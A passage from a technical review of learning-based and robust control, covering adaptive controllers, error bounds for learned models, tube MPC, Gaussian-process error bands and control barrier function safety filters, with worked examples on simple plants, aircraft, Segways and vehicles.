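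Boundedness does not guarantee good control. With a constant command of 10, the gain in their simulation kept reaching the edge region and leaving it in an endless cycle. The designer also has to choose a range that includes the gain the plant needs and excludes every gain that would destabilise it. This takes some knowledge of the dynamics that the model leaves out, and if those dynamics are slow enough, no such range exists. Hussain's later thesis, *Robust adaptive control in the presence of unmodeled dynamics* (2017), derives margins that a designer can compute for a class of linear plants with every state measured.

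For the constant disturbance of 3 on Rohrs's plant, the slow-drift calculation used above gives these end points:

| Update rule | Final gain θ | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|
| Original rule | rises past 17 | loop unstable |
| Dead zone, threshold 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.50 |
| Leakage, σ = 0.075 | 2.8 | 0.46 |
| e-modification, ν = 0.25 | 2.2 | 0.55 |
| Projection, limit 5 | 5 | 0.27 |

All four repairs stop the drift while θ is still far below the limit of 17, but they leave an error that the original rule would have kept reducing. They work only with suitable settings. For example, a dead zone with a threshold of 0.05 would let θ pass 17 before the updates stopped.

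### L1 control and Rohrs's example in flight

L1 adaptive control limits what the adaptation can do to the plant, and lets the estimate itself change quickly. It puts everything that the reference model fails to explain into a single unknown signal. A predictor runs alongside the plant:

dŷ/dt = −m ŷ + m(u + q)

where q is the current estimate of that signal and m is the speed of the reference model. The software corrects q rapidly in proportion to the prediction error, within projection limits, and subtracts a filtered version of it from the command:

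u = r − C(s) q

C(s) is a low-pass filter, so fast changes in q hardly reach the plant.

The guarantee takes the form of a small-gain test. Let L limit how steeply the unknown disturbance can vary with the output, and let H(s) be a transfer function that combines the plant, the reference model and the filter. If H is stable and

L × ‖H(s)(1 − C(s))‖ < 1

the plant's input and output stay close to those of an ideal controller that knows the unknown signal exactly and cancels it only at frequencies that the filter passes. The double bars stand for the L1 norm, the largest factor by which a system can amplify the peak of a signal. The method is named after it. A wider filter cancels more of the disturbance but leaves less margin for delay, the same compromise as in a fixed controller. The method also learns less than the name suggests, since q describes what is happening now and the controller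 keeps no lasting estimate of the plant's parameters.

Dobrokhodov and colleagues tested the method on their small aircraft. One of them, Lena Valavani, had also worked on Rohrs's example. The controllers adjusted the turn-rate commands sent to a commercial autopilot. Software added dynamics to the aircraft's measured response, which lowered the frequency at which the phase shift reached 180 degrees to 1.6 radians per second. The team tuned the L1 and model-reference controllers to tolerate about the same delay, 0.15 seconds.

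In simulation with the autopilot hardware, the model-reference controller tracked commands at 0.1 and 0.5 radians per second, showed bursting at 1, and drifted into instability at 1.6. With e-modification it stayed stable throughout but tracked poorly even at low frequencies. The L1 controller also stayed stable. It tracked precisely at 0.1 radians per second, and its tracking gradually worsened above 0.6, the bandwidth of its filter. Flight tests confirmed that the L1 system kept the aircraft stable and its performance predictable despite the added dynamics.

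These tests show that a real aircraft can stay stable while its controller adapts quickly. They are weaker evidence that L1 control is better than the older repairs, because Dobrokhodov and colleagues included the other controllers mainly to check their test set-up, and acknowledge that finer tuning might have improved those controllers' tracking.

### Adaptive control with neural networks

The older theory mostly covers linear plants. *Adaptive Control for General Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (Li, 2026) extends it to a broad class of nonlinear models, including deep neural networks. At every step, the controller uses least squares to refit the model to all the data so far, then chooses the input for which the model predicts the desired output. If the plant belongs to the model class, it stays stable on average and the mean squared tracking error falls to the noise variance, the lowest possible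 level. The proof doesn't require excitation or correct parameters.

It does require the parameters to stay within a known, bounded set, much as projection does. Li gives an example of what can happen otherwise. The model is

y(k+1) = u(k) − 2y(k) b(y(k) − θ)

where b is a narrow bump, equal to 1 at zero and to 0 beyond a distance of 0.25. The true θ is 0, and the output starts at 1 with a target of 0. There is no noise. At that distance from the true bump, the plant simply outputs whatever input it receives. But the software is free to choose θ = 1, which puts the bump at the current state, where there are no data yet. The model then predicts that an input of 2 will give 0, and the plant goes to 2. Next the software chooses θ = 2 and applies 4. At every step the model fits all the past data perfectly, and at every step the output doubles.

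Li also allows for unmodelled dynamics, such as the error of a neural network that cannot represent the plant exactly. Let the unmodelled term be at most δ times (1 + the size of the recent outputs and inputs). There is then a threshold δ₀ below which the plant remains stable, and the long-run excess in the mean squared error is at most

C δ^(4/(d+2))

where d is the number of adjustable parameters and C is a constant. For large networks this promises little accuracy. With two parameters, halving δ halves the bound. With 1,000 parameters, it lowers the bound by less than 0.3%. A larger network may bring δ down, but Li notes that it can also lower δ₀, and how the two compare for a given network remains an open question. Every model that the software might select must also have an input of moderate size that brings its prediction to the target, which an ordinary trained network need not have.

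Li's models may differ from one another only by an amount that grows in proportion to the state and input. If the unknown part can grow faster, some plants are beyond any adaptive controller. Liu (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Adaptive Stabilization with an Unknown Growth Exponent*, studies the plant

y(k+1) = a |y(k)|^b sign(y(k)) + u(k) + w(k+1)

with a bounded disturbance w and no limit on the input. Earlier work had shown that if b is known and only a is unknown, a controller can keep the plant bounded exactly when b is below 4. Liu proves that if b is uncertain too, even within an arbitrarily short interval, the critical value drops to 3√3/2, or about 2.6.

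Two unknown parameters are harder to handle because one observation cannot separate them. At y = 10, a = 1 with b = 3 and a = 1.26 with b = 2.9 both give 1,000. At y = 1,000, the first pair gives a billion and the second about 630 million, so a controller that relied on the wrong pair would miss by hundreds of millions. If b must be one of finitely many known values, such as 3 or 3.1, the limit returns to 4. If b can take any value between 3 and 3.1, no controller can guarantee stability.

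These are worst-case results: for each controller, there is some plant, starting state and sequence of disturbances that makes it fail. They also depend on dividing time into steps. Liu applies the theorem to a body moving through a hydraulic damper whose force grows as a power of the speed. A real damper can only slow the body down. The explosive growth appears in the step-by-step approximation, where braking at high speed can, in one step, leave the body moving faster in the opposite direction.

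## Designing controllers that tolerate model error

An adaptive controller handles uncertainty about the plant by changing its gains, whereas a robust controller uses fixed gains that the designer chooses to work for every plant within a stated distance of the model. Brunke and colleagues point out that robust design requires a known bound on everything the model leaves out. When the model comes from data, the bound usually has to come from data too. The common method is to fit a model, bound its error, and design one controller for all the plants that the bound allows.

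### Bounding the error of a linear model

Dean, Mania and colleagues (2017), in *On the Sample Complexity of the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, work through the recipe for a linear plant, x(k+1) = A x(k) + B u(k) + w(k), with n states and p inputs. They run N short experiments with random inputs, each starting from zero, and estimate A and B by least squares. Their proof uses only the last step of each experiment, because steps within one experiment depend on each other and separate experiments do not. If N is not too small, then with probability at least 1 − δ

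‖B̂ − B‖ ≤ 16 (σ_w/σ_u) √((n + 2p) ln(36/δ) / N)

where σ_w and σ_u are the standard deviations of the noise and the inputs. The bound for A has the same form, but in place of σ_u it has a number that measures how far the inputs and noise together move the state in the direction that is hardest to excite. Instability helps here. For the earlier plant with a = 1.2 and b = 1, inputs as strong as the noise and ten-step experiments, the bound on a is 13 times tighter than the bound on b. Restarting from zero each time keeps the unstable state from running away.

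The constants are too loose for design work. With 100 such experiments and δ = 5%, the formula limits the error in b to 7.1, when b itself is 1. The actual error would stay below about 0.2 in 95% of data sets. Dean and colleagues therefore give a second bound, which uses the recorded states and inputs themselves. Let φ be the vector (x, u), and let E be the matrix with the errors in A, transposed, stacked above those in B. Then

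E Eᵀ ≤ C (Σ φφᵀ)⁻¹

in the sense that the right side minus the left has no negative eigenvalues. C depends on the noise, the confidence level and the number of states and inputs. In the same example this limits the error in b to about 0.5.

The second bound is narrow in directions where the data vary a lot and wide where they vary little. For data recorded under u = −0.5x with no test signal, it is infinitely wide along the line of models that fit equally well. A correctly computed error set can therefore reveal a lack of excitation that doesn't show up in the prediction error.

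For practical designs, Dean and colleagues suggest a bootstrap. The software simulates the fitted model with fresh inputs and noise, fits a new model to the simulated data, and records how far the new model's matrices are from those of the original fitted model. After many repetitions, the 95th percentile of these distances serves as the error limit. The bootstrap uses every recorded step, but its limit is not proven here, and Dean and colleagues suggest the proven bounds for safety-critical plants.

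### One controller for the whole set

The designer now looks for the controller with the lowest worst-case cost:

minimise over controllers the maximum of J over all ‖Δ_A‖ ≤ ε_A and ‖Δ_B‖ ≤ ε_B

where Δ_A and Δ_B are the possible errors in the two matrices and J is the linear-quadratic cost. Searching over gains directly is hard, because the cost is not a convex function of the gain and a search can get stuck. Dean and colleagues search over the closed loop's responses instead, a method called system level synthesis. Let Φ_x(k) and Φ_u(k) describe how the state and the input respond k steps after a push. For a known plant they only have to satisfy

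Φ_x(k+1) = A Φ_x(k) + B Φ_u(k), starting from Φ_x(1) = I

These equations are linear in the unknown responses, so standard software can solve the problem reliably. When the designer uses Â and B̂ in place of the true matrices, the leftover term Δ_A Φ_x + Δ_B Φ_u acts as a second loop around the first. The small-gain test guarantees stability if the second loop's amplification is below 1.

For a plant with one state and a fixed gain K, the condition becomes

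ε_a + K ε_b < 1 − |â − b̂K|

The left side is the most the model error can add to the closed-loop factor, and the right side is the margin the design leaves. The table applies this to â = 1.2 and b̂ = 1, with the same limit ε on both errors and equal weights on squared deviation and squared input. Costs are in units of the noise variance. A designer who knew the plant exactly would choose a gain of 0.79, which gives a cost of 1.95.

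| Error limit ε | Worst cost with gain 0.79 | Best robust gain | Worst cost with robust gain | Cost of robust gain if the model is exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.48 | 0.95 | 2.37 | 2.03 |
| 0.2 | 3.93 | 1.15 | 3.02 | 2.33 |
| 0.3 | 15.1 | 1.20 | 4.32 | 2.44 |
| 0.4 | unstable | 1.20 | 10.8 | 2.44 |
| 0.46 | unstable | none | – | – |

With a small error limit, robust design gains almost nothing, which fits Mania and colleagues' finding that treating the model as exact is efficient when errors are small. At an error limit of 0.3, robust design helps a lot, but it performs 25% worse if the model is exact. Above about 0.45, the set contains plants that need incompatible gains, so no fixed gain stabilises them all. The only remedies are more data or a controller that adapts.

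Dean and colleagues prove that the relative extra cost of their robust controller is, with probability 1 − δ and for large enough N, at most

C √((n + p) ln(1/δ) / N)

so four times as many experiments halve it. C depends on the plant, the cost weights, the length of each experiment and the noise and input levels. In their simulation, designing from the fitted model alone frequently gave an unstable loop even with abundant data, while the robust method found a stabilising controller from few observations.

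### Plans that leave room for error

Many plants also have hard limits, such as a maximum speed or temperature, and stability alone does not keep the plant within them. Robust MPC handles this by planning against tighter limits than the real ones. Brunke and colleagues describe the most common version, tube-based MPC. The planner works out a path x̄ and inputs ū with the model, and a fixed feedback rule corrects deviations from the plan:

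u = ū − K(x − x̄)

Schoellig and colleagues show how learned error limits enter. If the state stays within X and the input within U, and single pushes from noise are at most W, the total unexplained push per step is at most

w_max = ε_a X + ε_b U + W

The deviation from the plan then never exceeds the tube radius r = w_max / (1 − |â − b̂K|). The planner keeps the planned state x̄ within X − r and the planned input ū within U − Kr, so the real state and input stay within X and U.

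Suppose the same plant has to keep both x and u between −1 and 1, with noise up to 0.05 and K = 0.7. With an error limit of 0.05 on both parameters, r is 0.3, so the plan can use states within 0.7 of zero and inputs within 0.79. With a limit of 0.2, r is 0.9 and the planned states must stay within 0.1 of zero. At 0.25, the tube is wider than the permitted range and no plan exists. The best choice of K, 1.2, raises the largest workable error limit to 0.39. This is still below the 0.45 limit for stability alone, partly because the method treats the model error as a new worst-case disturbance at every step.

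The formula for w_max holds only while x and u stay within their limits. The tightened limits in tube-based MPC ensure that they do, so the formula remains valid. Any bound on model error that relies on the plant staying in some region needs a similar guarantee that the plant will stay there.

### Error bands from Gaussian processes

For a nonlinear plant, the model's error usually varies from place to place. A Gaussian process can estimate it. It is a probability distribution over functions, which the designer specifies with a kernel κ(z, z′), a formula for how closely the function's values at two points are related. Each point z combines a state and an input. Let Γ be the list of errors that a basic model made at the recorded points. At a new point z, the process gives a best estimate of the error and a variance:

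μ(z) = kᵀ (K + σ_w² I)⁻¹ Γ

σ²(z) = κ(z, z) − kᵀ (K + σ_w² I)⁻¹ k

Here K is the matrix of kernel values between the recorded points, and k is the vector of kernel values between those points and z. The band μ ± βσ is narrow near the data and widens away from them. With β = 2, it contains the true value at any one point about 95% of the time, provided the kernel and the noise model are correct.

A planner has to carry this uncertainty over several steps. If the errors at successive steps are independent with standard deviation σ, a plant with a = 1.2 and no correction accumulates an uncertainty of 9.2σ in ten steps. With feedback that halves deviations, the figure is 1.15σ. But a learned model tends to repeat an error in the same region. If the errors all point the same way, the total is 26σ without correction and 2σ with feedback. Schoellig and colleagues note that many implementations neglect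 this correlation to keep the calculation manageable.

Their simulated car, which has to keep its speed v below 0.6, uses the tightened limit

|v| + β σ_v ≤ 0.6

The car broke its limit earlier with β set to 0. Raising β to 2 reduced the violations but increased the cost of the trip. Taking measurements on the stretch of terrain that previously had none narrowed the band, and with β still at 2, the car then completed the trip at lower cost and without violations.

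Jimenez Rodriguez, Rosolia and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Control an Unstable System with One Minute of Data*, tested a Gaussian-process model on a physical Segway, a two-wheeled vehicle that falls over without control. They attached a 2-kilogram weight that the existing model did not include, recorded about a minute of driving and selected 100 data points. At every step, the software linearised the learned model along the previous plan and used the result for MPC. For the test, they attached 4 kilograms, off-centre and free to sway, and pushed the vehicle. It stayed upright through five pushes with the learned model but fell after the third with the original model.

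The learned model captured some of the weight's asymmetry, so the controller drove the two wheels differently, whereas with the original model it always drove them alike. This is evidence that a modest amount of data can correct a dangerous mismatch. It does not test error bands, because the controller relied on μ and largely ignored σ.

### Learning how fast a Lyapunov function falls

Another approach to nonlinear plants learns only the part of the error that matters for stability. A Lyapunov function V is zero at the target and positive elsewhere, so if V keeps falling, the plant approaches the target. V is a control Lyapunov function if at every state some input satisfies

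dV/dt ≤ −c ‖η‖²

where η contains the tracking error and its rate of change, and c is positive. For most robots dV/dt depends linearly on the input, so software can find the smallest input that satisfies this condition by solving a simple optimisation problem at each step.

If the model is wrong, its value for dV/dt is wrong too. Taylor, Dorobantu and colleagues (2019), in *Episodic Learning with Control Lyapunov Functions for Uncertain Robotic Systems*, write the true value as

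dV/dt = (dV/dt)_model + d₁(x)·u + d₀(x)

and train neural networks to estimate d₁ and d₀. For a Segway moving in a plane, this means learning two quantities instead of four. They simulated such a vehicle with masses, inertias and motor parameters changed by up to 10%. The controller designed from the original model failed to follow the planned tilt. Taylor and colleagues then ran 20 experiments, adding a learned correction to a simple controller and trusting it more each time. The final controller followed the plan better than either the simple or the model-based one, and ten repetitions of the whole procedure gave similar results.

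Many pairs of d₁ and d₀ fit the same data, so the method adds random variation to the inputs during training, for the same reason that a linear model needs a test signal. The method does not bound the error that remains after training. If that error is at most ε, a robust version would require the estimated dV/dt to be below −c‖η‖² − ε. Close to the target, the input has too little effect on V to meet this stricter condition, so the designer can only guarantee that the plant ends up near the target.

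Taylor and colleagues assume that V, which they derive from the model, is also a control Lyapunov function for the real plant. The assumption is reasonable if the input acts directly on the acceleration, as in their model. A motor lag would violate it, because the acceleration would depend on torque the motor has already built up, and the current input would not immediately affect dV/dt.

### Training on many simulated plants

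Domain randomisation applies the same idea to policies trained in a simulator. At the start of each training run, the software draws a set of physical parameters ξ, such as masses and friction, and keeps them fixed until the run ends. The policy π maximises

J(π) = average over ξ of [total reward of π on plant ξ]

The randomised parameter ranges serve as the error set, but the objective is average performance rather than worst-case performance. A policy that scores 100 on 99% of the plants and 0 on the rest averages 99, so it beats a policy that scores 95 on all of them. Randomisation also covers only the parameters the simulator contains.

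Yonezawa, Yonezawa and Kajiwara (2026), in *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning*, combined domain randomization with a conventional controller. Their test bench imitates a car's powertrain with three masses, springs and a motor. An adjustable gap between the parts reproduces backlash in gears. When the driving force changes suddenly, the parts cross the gap, collide and vibrate. A fixed linear controller, designed for a model without the gap, supplies most of the input, and a small neural network adds a limited correction. They trained the network while varying six physical parameters, including the width of the gap, by up to 50% in either direction.

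In simulation, the combination helped most when parameter values and commands were extreme. Over 256 such cases, its average tracking error was 1.09, compared with 1.67 for the fixed controller and 1.48 for a policy trained without the fixed controller. For randomly drawn parameters, the fixed controller had a slightly lower average error than the combination, though its results varied more. Robustness again reduced accuracy when the plant matched the model exactly, with the combination's error 35% higher than the fixed controller's.

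On the bench, they ran the trained networks without further tuning and measured the total tracking error of the mass that represents the car's body:

| Controller | Gap of 5 mm | Gap of 7.5 mm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.739 | 1.119 |
| Randomised policy alone | 0.400 | 0.546 |
| Fixed controller alone | 0.263 | 0.369 |
| Both | 0.234 | 0.361 |

The network mainly softened collisions. As the gap opened, it counteracted the fixed controller's command and slowed the motor before contact. Adding it lowered the error by 11% with the smaller gap and by 2% with the larger one. The 2% reduction is only about twice the spread between the five trained networks, so it is weak evidence of an improvement. Yonezawa and colleagues attribute the remaining overshoot partly to friction and spring behaviour that the simulator did not include.

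### Is the powertrain's mismatch really bounded?

Yonezawa and colleagues also derive a bound on the state. They put everything the linear model omits into one term, Δ:

dx/dt = A x + B u + Δ

They assume that Δ never exceeds some size Δ̄, that outside signals never exceed w̄, and that the network's correction never exceeds ū, which its output layer enforces. A Lyapunov function then shows that the state eventually stays within a fixed distance of zero. For a one-state loop that decays at rate λ in the model, and with all three signals acting on the state at full strength, this distance is

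(w̄ + ū + Δ̄) / λ

The general formula uses matrices instead of these numbers, but it is still a weighted sum of the three limits. Yonezawa and colleagues conclude that however badly the network behaves, it can only widen the bound and cannot destabilise the loop.

The assumption is sound for the gap itself. While the parts are not touching, the springs carry no force, and once they touch, the force differs from the linear model's by a constant. This error cannot exceed the stiffness times the width of the gap, however far the parts move. But Δ also includes errors in masses and damping, which grow in proportion to the motion. A delay adds an error that grows with the input, and a spring that stiffens as it stretches can add one that grows even faster. Yonezawa and colleagues claim the limit Δ̄ only for the operating region, and their proof does not show that the plant stays there.

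A plant with one state shows how this can fail. Let the model be dx/dt = x + u and the controller u = −3x, so that λ = 2. Suppose the real actuator delivers only 30% of the modelled force. The mismatch is then 2.1x, which is at most 2.1 while x is between −1 and 1. With no other disturbances, the formula gives a bound of 1.05, but the real plant follows dx/dt = 0.1x, so x grows without limit. The bound is not valid because it lies outside the region where the mismatch is at most 2.1. If the actuator delivered 50%, the mismatch would be at most 1.5 and the bound would be 0.75, which lies inside the region, and the real loop would be stable. A designer can make the same check for the powertrain.

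The bench experiments do not test this weakness, because the powertrain stays bounded even without control. They show that the correction can reduce vibration, but not whether the bound would hold for a plant that needs its controller to stay stable.

### Confident bounds that are false

Every stability guarantee so far depends on the true plant being in the set. The data alone cannot confirm that it is, because calculating the set already requires assuming a form for the plant and the noise.

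Lippi's robot joint, whose dynamics include the term 0.15x³, is a simple test case. Suppose an engineer records 1,000 steps with x spread evenly between −0.3 and 0.3, and fits a straight line with error bars. At x = 2, the usual 95% band is about ±0.02, but the prediction is wrong by about 1.2. With 100,000 steps, the band shrinks to ±0.002, but the error is still about 1.2.

A Gaussian process can represent the cubic term, but it can fail in the same way if the kernel is wrong. Software often tunes the kernel to the data. In this record the cubic term never exceeds 0.004, so the tuning might select a kernel for functions of about that size. Data can only narrow the band from its starting width, so at x = 2 it would be at most ±0.008. The formula for σ² does not contain the measured errors Γ, so even a measurement far from the prediction does not widen the band unless the software tunes the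 kernel again. In the terrain example of Schoellig and colleagues, a Gaussian process with the wrong kernel settings gave a biased prediction and a band that was too narrow, much like the model built from the wrong waves.

A wrong noise model also makes confidence bands unreliable. If the noise is twice as strong as the designer assumes, a nominal 95% band contains the true value about 67% of the time. If the designer assumes the noise is independent from step to step but its correlation between steps is 0.9, a nominal 95% band for a constant offset contains the true value about 35% of the time. When feedback ties the input to a disturbance, as in the earlier example where the estimate of b settled at 0.79 instead of 1, a standard confidence set shrinks around the wrong value. The bootstrap does not reveal these errors because it simulates the fitted model with the assumed noise.

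Making the set larger helps only if it grows in the right direction. Suppose the plant with a = 1.2 and b = 1 really receives each input one step late:

x(k+1) = 1.2 x(k) + u(k−1)

No values of a and b describe this plant, because the model leaves out its delay. With u = −Kx, the loop is stable only for K between 0.2 and 1, so the ordinary gain of 0.79 still works. But a designer who allowed for errors of ±0.3 in a and b would have chosen a gain of 1.2, which is above the limit set by the delay and makes the oscillations grow by about 10% a step. If the designer had also included the delay in the set of possible models, the chosen gain would have been lower.

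Schoellig and colleagues also note that valid confidence regions are often hard to obtain or too conservative to use. Designers therefore often choose β or the parameter ranges by testing. The resulting controller may work well, but the stated probability is no longer proven.

### Building physics into the model

Known physics can shrink the set without more data, by excluding plants that could not exist. Drgoňa, Nghiem and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Physics-Informed Machine Learning for Dynamics and Control*, review several ways to do this. One adds a neural network only for the unknown terms of a known equation. Another, the port-Hamiltonian model, builds in an energy balance:

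dx/dt = (J − R) ∇H(x) + G u, with output y = Gᵀ ∇H(x)

H is the stored energy and ∇H its gradient. J describes how energy moves between parts of the plant, R how friction removes it, and G how the input supplies it. Neural networks can learn all four. Writing J as S − Sᵀ and R as LLᵀ, for any matrices S and L, ensures that

dH/dt = −∇Hᵀ R ∇H + yᵀu ≤ yᵀu

whatever the networks' weights, because the J term cancels and the R term is never positive. The model can therefore never gain more energy than the input supplies. An ordinary network has no such restriction, and its rollouts can gain energy from nowhere.

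A model that obeys the energy balance can still be inaccurate. Drgoňa and colleagues point out that even its resting point can be wrong unless the designer adds a condition to fix it. Treating H as a Gaussian process gives error bands that contain only models obeying the balance, but the bands still depend on the kernel. The balance can also fail to hold for the signals the engineer recorded. If u is the commanded force and y the measured speed, the balance limits the phase shift between them in a linear model to at most 90 degrees. A delay between the command and the force pushes the shift past this limit at high frequencies, so no model of this kind fits, however much data there is.

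Some methods go further and force the learned model to be stable. Drgoňa and colleagues describe one that maps the state into new coordinates, where a matrix predicts how it evolves, and constrains every eigenvalue of that matrix to a magnitude below 1. This prevents unrealistic long-range predictions for a plant that settles by itself. For a Segway or an unstable aircraft, the constraint would rule out any model that matches the true plant, and the learned model would wrongly predict that the machine remains stable with its controller switched off.

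## Safety filters, monitors and fallback controllers

A designer can also leave the learned controller unchanged and add software that checks it while the plant runs. A safety filter changes a command when a model predicts that the command would make the plant unsafe. A monitor compares predictions with measurements, and a fallback controller takes over when the learned one is no longer reliable. All three depend on some knowledge of the plant, so a wrong model can make them fail too.

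### The barrier condition

Many filters use a control barrier function h(x), which is zero or positive at safe states and negative at unsafe ones. For a vehicle approaching a wall, h can be the distance to the wall. The filter requires

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive number that the designer chooses. Far from the edge of the safe set h may fall quickly, close to the edge only slowly, and at the edge not at all. If the condition always holds, h(t) is at least h(0)e^(−αt), so a plant that starts safe stays safe. For controllers that work in time steps, *Predictive Control Barrier Functions for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Unmodeled Delays* (2025) gives the equivalent condition h(x(k+1)) ≥ (1 − λ)h(x(k)), with λ between 0 and 1.

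Let the model be dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, and let u_L be the learned controller's command. At each moment, the filter applies the input u that solves

minimise ‖u − u_L‖² subject to ∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −αh(x)

The safety filter makes the smallest change to the command u that meets the condition. The constraint is linear in u, so software can solve the problem quickly. But the constraint's left side is the model's prediction of dh/dt, and the guarantee depends on the plant's real dh/dt.

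Choosing h also takes a model. If the input is a braking force, it has no immediate effect on how fast the distance shrinks, because it first has to change the speed. Seiler, Jankovic and Hellstrom (2021), in *Control Barrier Functions With Unmodeled Dynamics Using Integral Quadratic Constraints*, describe the usual solution, which puts the condition on the second derivative:

d²h/dt² ≥ −α²h − 2α dh/dt

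The designer therefore has to know how many steps lie between the command and its effect on h.

A barrier filter starts to intervene before the plant reaches the edge of the safe set, and α sets how early. In *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions*, Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025) write that existing filters that use a precomputed set of safe states typically intervene only at its boundary. They turn such a set into a barrier so that the designer can also tune how early the filter intervenes.

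### A vehicle with lagging brakes

Let D be the vehicle's distance from the wall and u the commanded speed. Suppose that in the filter's model the vehicle reaches any commanded speed instantly, so dD/dt = −u. With h = D, the condition becomes a speed limit, u ≤ αD. If α is 1 per second, a vehicle travelling at 10 metres per second starts to slow down 10 metres from the wall. In the model, its distance t seconds later is 10e^(−t) metres, which never reaches zero.

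The real speed v lags behind the command:

dv/dt = (u − v)/τ

When the command follows the limit, the distance obeys

τ d²D/dt² + dD/dt + αD = 0

If ατ is above 1/4, the solutions of this equation oscillate around D = 0, so the vehicle hits the wall. With a lag τ of 0.5 seconds, the distance is 10e^(−t) cos t, and the vehicle reaches the wall after 1.57 seconds at 2.1 metres per second. The filter's constraint holds at every moment up to the impact because it is applied to the commanded speed, which is zero by then.

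While the filter is active, it is a feedback loop with gain α. Like the integrator with a delay, it tolerates less lag as the gain rises. An α of 0.5 is just low enough for this vehicle, but the filter then starts to slow it 20 metres from the wall. A designer who knew about the lag could use the condition on the second derivative. With α = 1, this gives u ≤ 0.5D, the same limit as the simpler filter with α = 0.5.

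When a safety filter intervenes, it also changes the control loop whose stability margins the designer checked. In *Closed-Loop Model-Based Control Barrier Functions with Application to Robust Flight Envelope Protection* (2026), a standard filter kept a simulated aircraft within its pitch-rate limits but changed the closed-loop dynamics so much that the original margin guarantees no longer applied.

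### Adding a margin

One repair treats everything the model omits as an error d in the input, of size at most δ. *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions* (2018) developed barrier functions for this case. In the version that Alan, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Controller Synthesis with Tunable Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions*, build on, the filter demands more of the model than before:

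predicted dh/dt ≥ −αh + ‖L‖²/ε

Here L = ∇h·g measures how strongly the input moves h, and a smaller ε gives a larger margin. The input error can lower the real dh/dt by at most ‖L‖δ. Completing the square shows that ‖L‖²/ε − ‖L‖δ is never below −εδ²/4, so

h ≥ −εδ²/(4α)

for a plant that starts safe. The plant may leave the safe set, but only by this much.

For the vehicle with the lag of 0.5 seconds, α = 1 and ε = 1, the speed limit becomes D − 1. If the vehicle can reverse, it comes within 0.33 metres of the wall and then backs off to 1 metre. The gap between its commanded and actual speeds reaches 3.2 metres per second, so the formula guarantees only that D stays above −2.6 metres. This bound is far below the actual minimum because it must hold even for an error that pushes towards the wall at full strength indefinitely, whereas the real error soon fades.

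Alan and colleagues simulated a heavy truck following a vehicle that braked hard from 15 metres per second to a stop. They designed the controller from a simple model and tested it on a detailed one, in which the engine, gearbox, tyres and brakes delayed the truck's response. Without a margin, the truck avoided a crash but came closer than the required distance. A margin with ε = 2.5 was too small to prevent this. With ε = 1.5 the truck kept the required distance but left a much larger gap when cruising, which would invite other drivers to cut in. Letting ε grow with h solved this problem, because the margin then mattered only near the edge of the safe set.

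*Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles* (Alan, Taylor and colleagues, 2022) reports a follow-up on a full-size truck, in which the design without a margin led to a collision. With a margin based on measured disturbances from the truck's actuators, the truck braked early and hard enough to keep a safe distance.

However, a limit δ measured with one controller may not hold for a more abrupt one, because a lag causes a larger error when the command changes faster.

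*Robust Safety Filters for Lipschitz-Bounded Adaptive Closed-Loop Systems with Structured Uncertainties* (2026) instead applies the filter to a model the designer knows, the reference model of an adaptive controller. The controller then makes the plant follow that model, but the filter still needs a margin for the tracking error while the controller adapts.

### Bounding how the error responds to commands

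Seiler and colleagues account for the link between the error and the command. In their example, a simulated point mass must pass a round obstacle. The filter works on the model, but with an input delay of 0.13 seconds, the mass slightly enters the forbidden area and the forces oscillate while the filter is active. Longer delays cause larger violations.

They write the real input as u + w, where w is what the omitted dynamics add. For a delay, w(t) = u(t − τ) − u(t). The designer chooses a filter F whose output z, when u is its input, satisfies

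∫₀ᵀ e^(αt) (z² − w²) dt ≥ 0 for every T

This is an integral quadratic constraint. It limits the error's accumulated energy relative to the command's, but the error may still be large at any single moment. F sets the limit at each frequency, much as W does in multiplicative uncertainty.

The safety filter then requires, for every possible w,

dh/dt − λ(z² − w²) ≥ −αh

with a positive number λ. Multiplying by e^(αt) and integrating shows that h(T)e^(αT) − h(0) is at least λ times the integral above, which is never negative. So h stays non-negative. The worst possible w is −L/(2λ), and inserting it gives a condition the software can check:

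predicted dh/dt ≥ −αh + ‖L‖²/(4λ) + λz²

The first added term resembles the margin from input-to-state safety. The second grows when recent commands have been large or have changed quickly.

In the simulation, the new filter steered the mass on a wider path around the obstacle and reduced the oscillations. But the problem may have no solution at some states, because a stronger correction also increases λz². A smaller λ makes a solution more likely and the path more cautious. The guarantee requires a solution at every moment and a limit F that covers the plant's actual delay.

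### Learning the barrier from data

For complicated plants, designers may not be able to write down a valid h. Tayal, Tayal and colleagues (2025), in *V-OCBF*, train a neural network B to serve as the barrier, using only recorded data. Let ℓ(x) be the distance to the nearest obstacle, negative inside it. The barrier should satisfy

B(x) = min{ ℓ(x), max over u of B(next state) }

so that a state counts as safe only if some input keeps the plant safe from then on. Taking the maximum over all inputs would require predictions for inputs that nobody recorded. Tayal and colleagues avoid this by training on recorded next states only and giving extra weight to the safest ones. The running filter still needs a model to calculate how the input changes B, and they fit a second network for that.

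They tested the method on a simulated vehicle that moves at constant speed and steers around a round obstacle:

| Where the learned model was used | Runs without a collision |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (the filter had the exact dynamics) | 99.52% |
| In the filter only | 98.28% |
| In the filter and in training the barrier | 94.64% |

Each percentage has an uncertainty of about half a point, so the first drop might be due to chance, but the second is clear. Using the model for training roughly tripled the failures, from 1.7% to 5.4%. Model exploitation would produce this pattern, because the barrier would mark unsafe states as safe wherever the model's predictions are too optimistic.

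The filter still worked fairly well with a worse model. When the model was trained for a quarter of the usual time, it had three times the prediction error, but 96.32% of the runs were safe. Random noise of up to 20% of the steering range made hardly any difference. Neither test covers a lag like the one in the vehicle's brakes, because random noise partly cancels from step to step and the simulated steering responds at once. Tayal and colleagues also state that the method has no formal guarantee because of errors in the two networks.

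### Safe regions under worst-case model error

Reachability analysis computes the safe states and a controller for them together. Wang, Borquez and Bansal (2024), in *Providing Safety Assurances for Systems with Unknown Dynamics*, apply it to a learned model with error terms:

dx/dt = f₁(x) + d₁ + (f₂(x) + d₂)u

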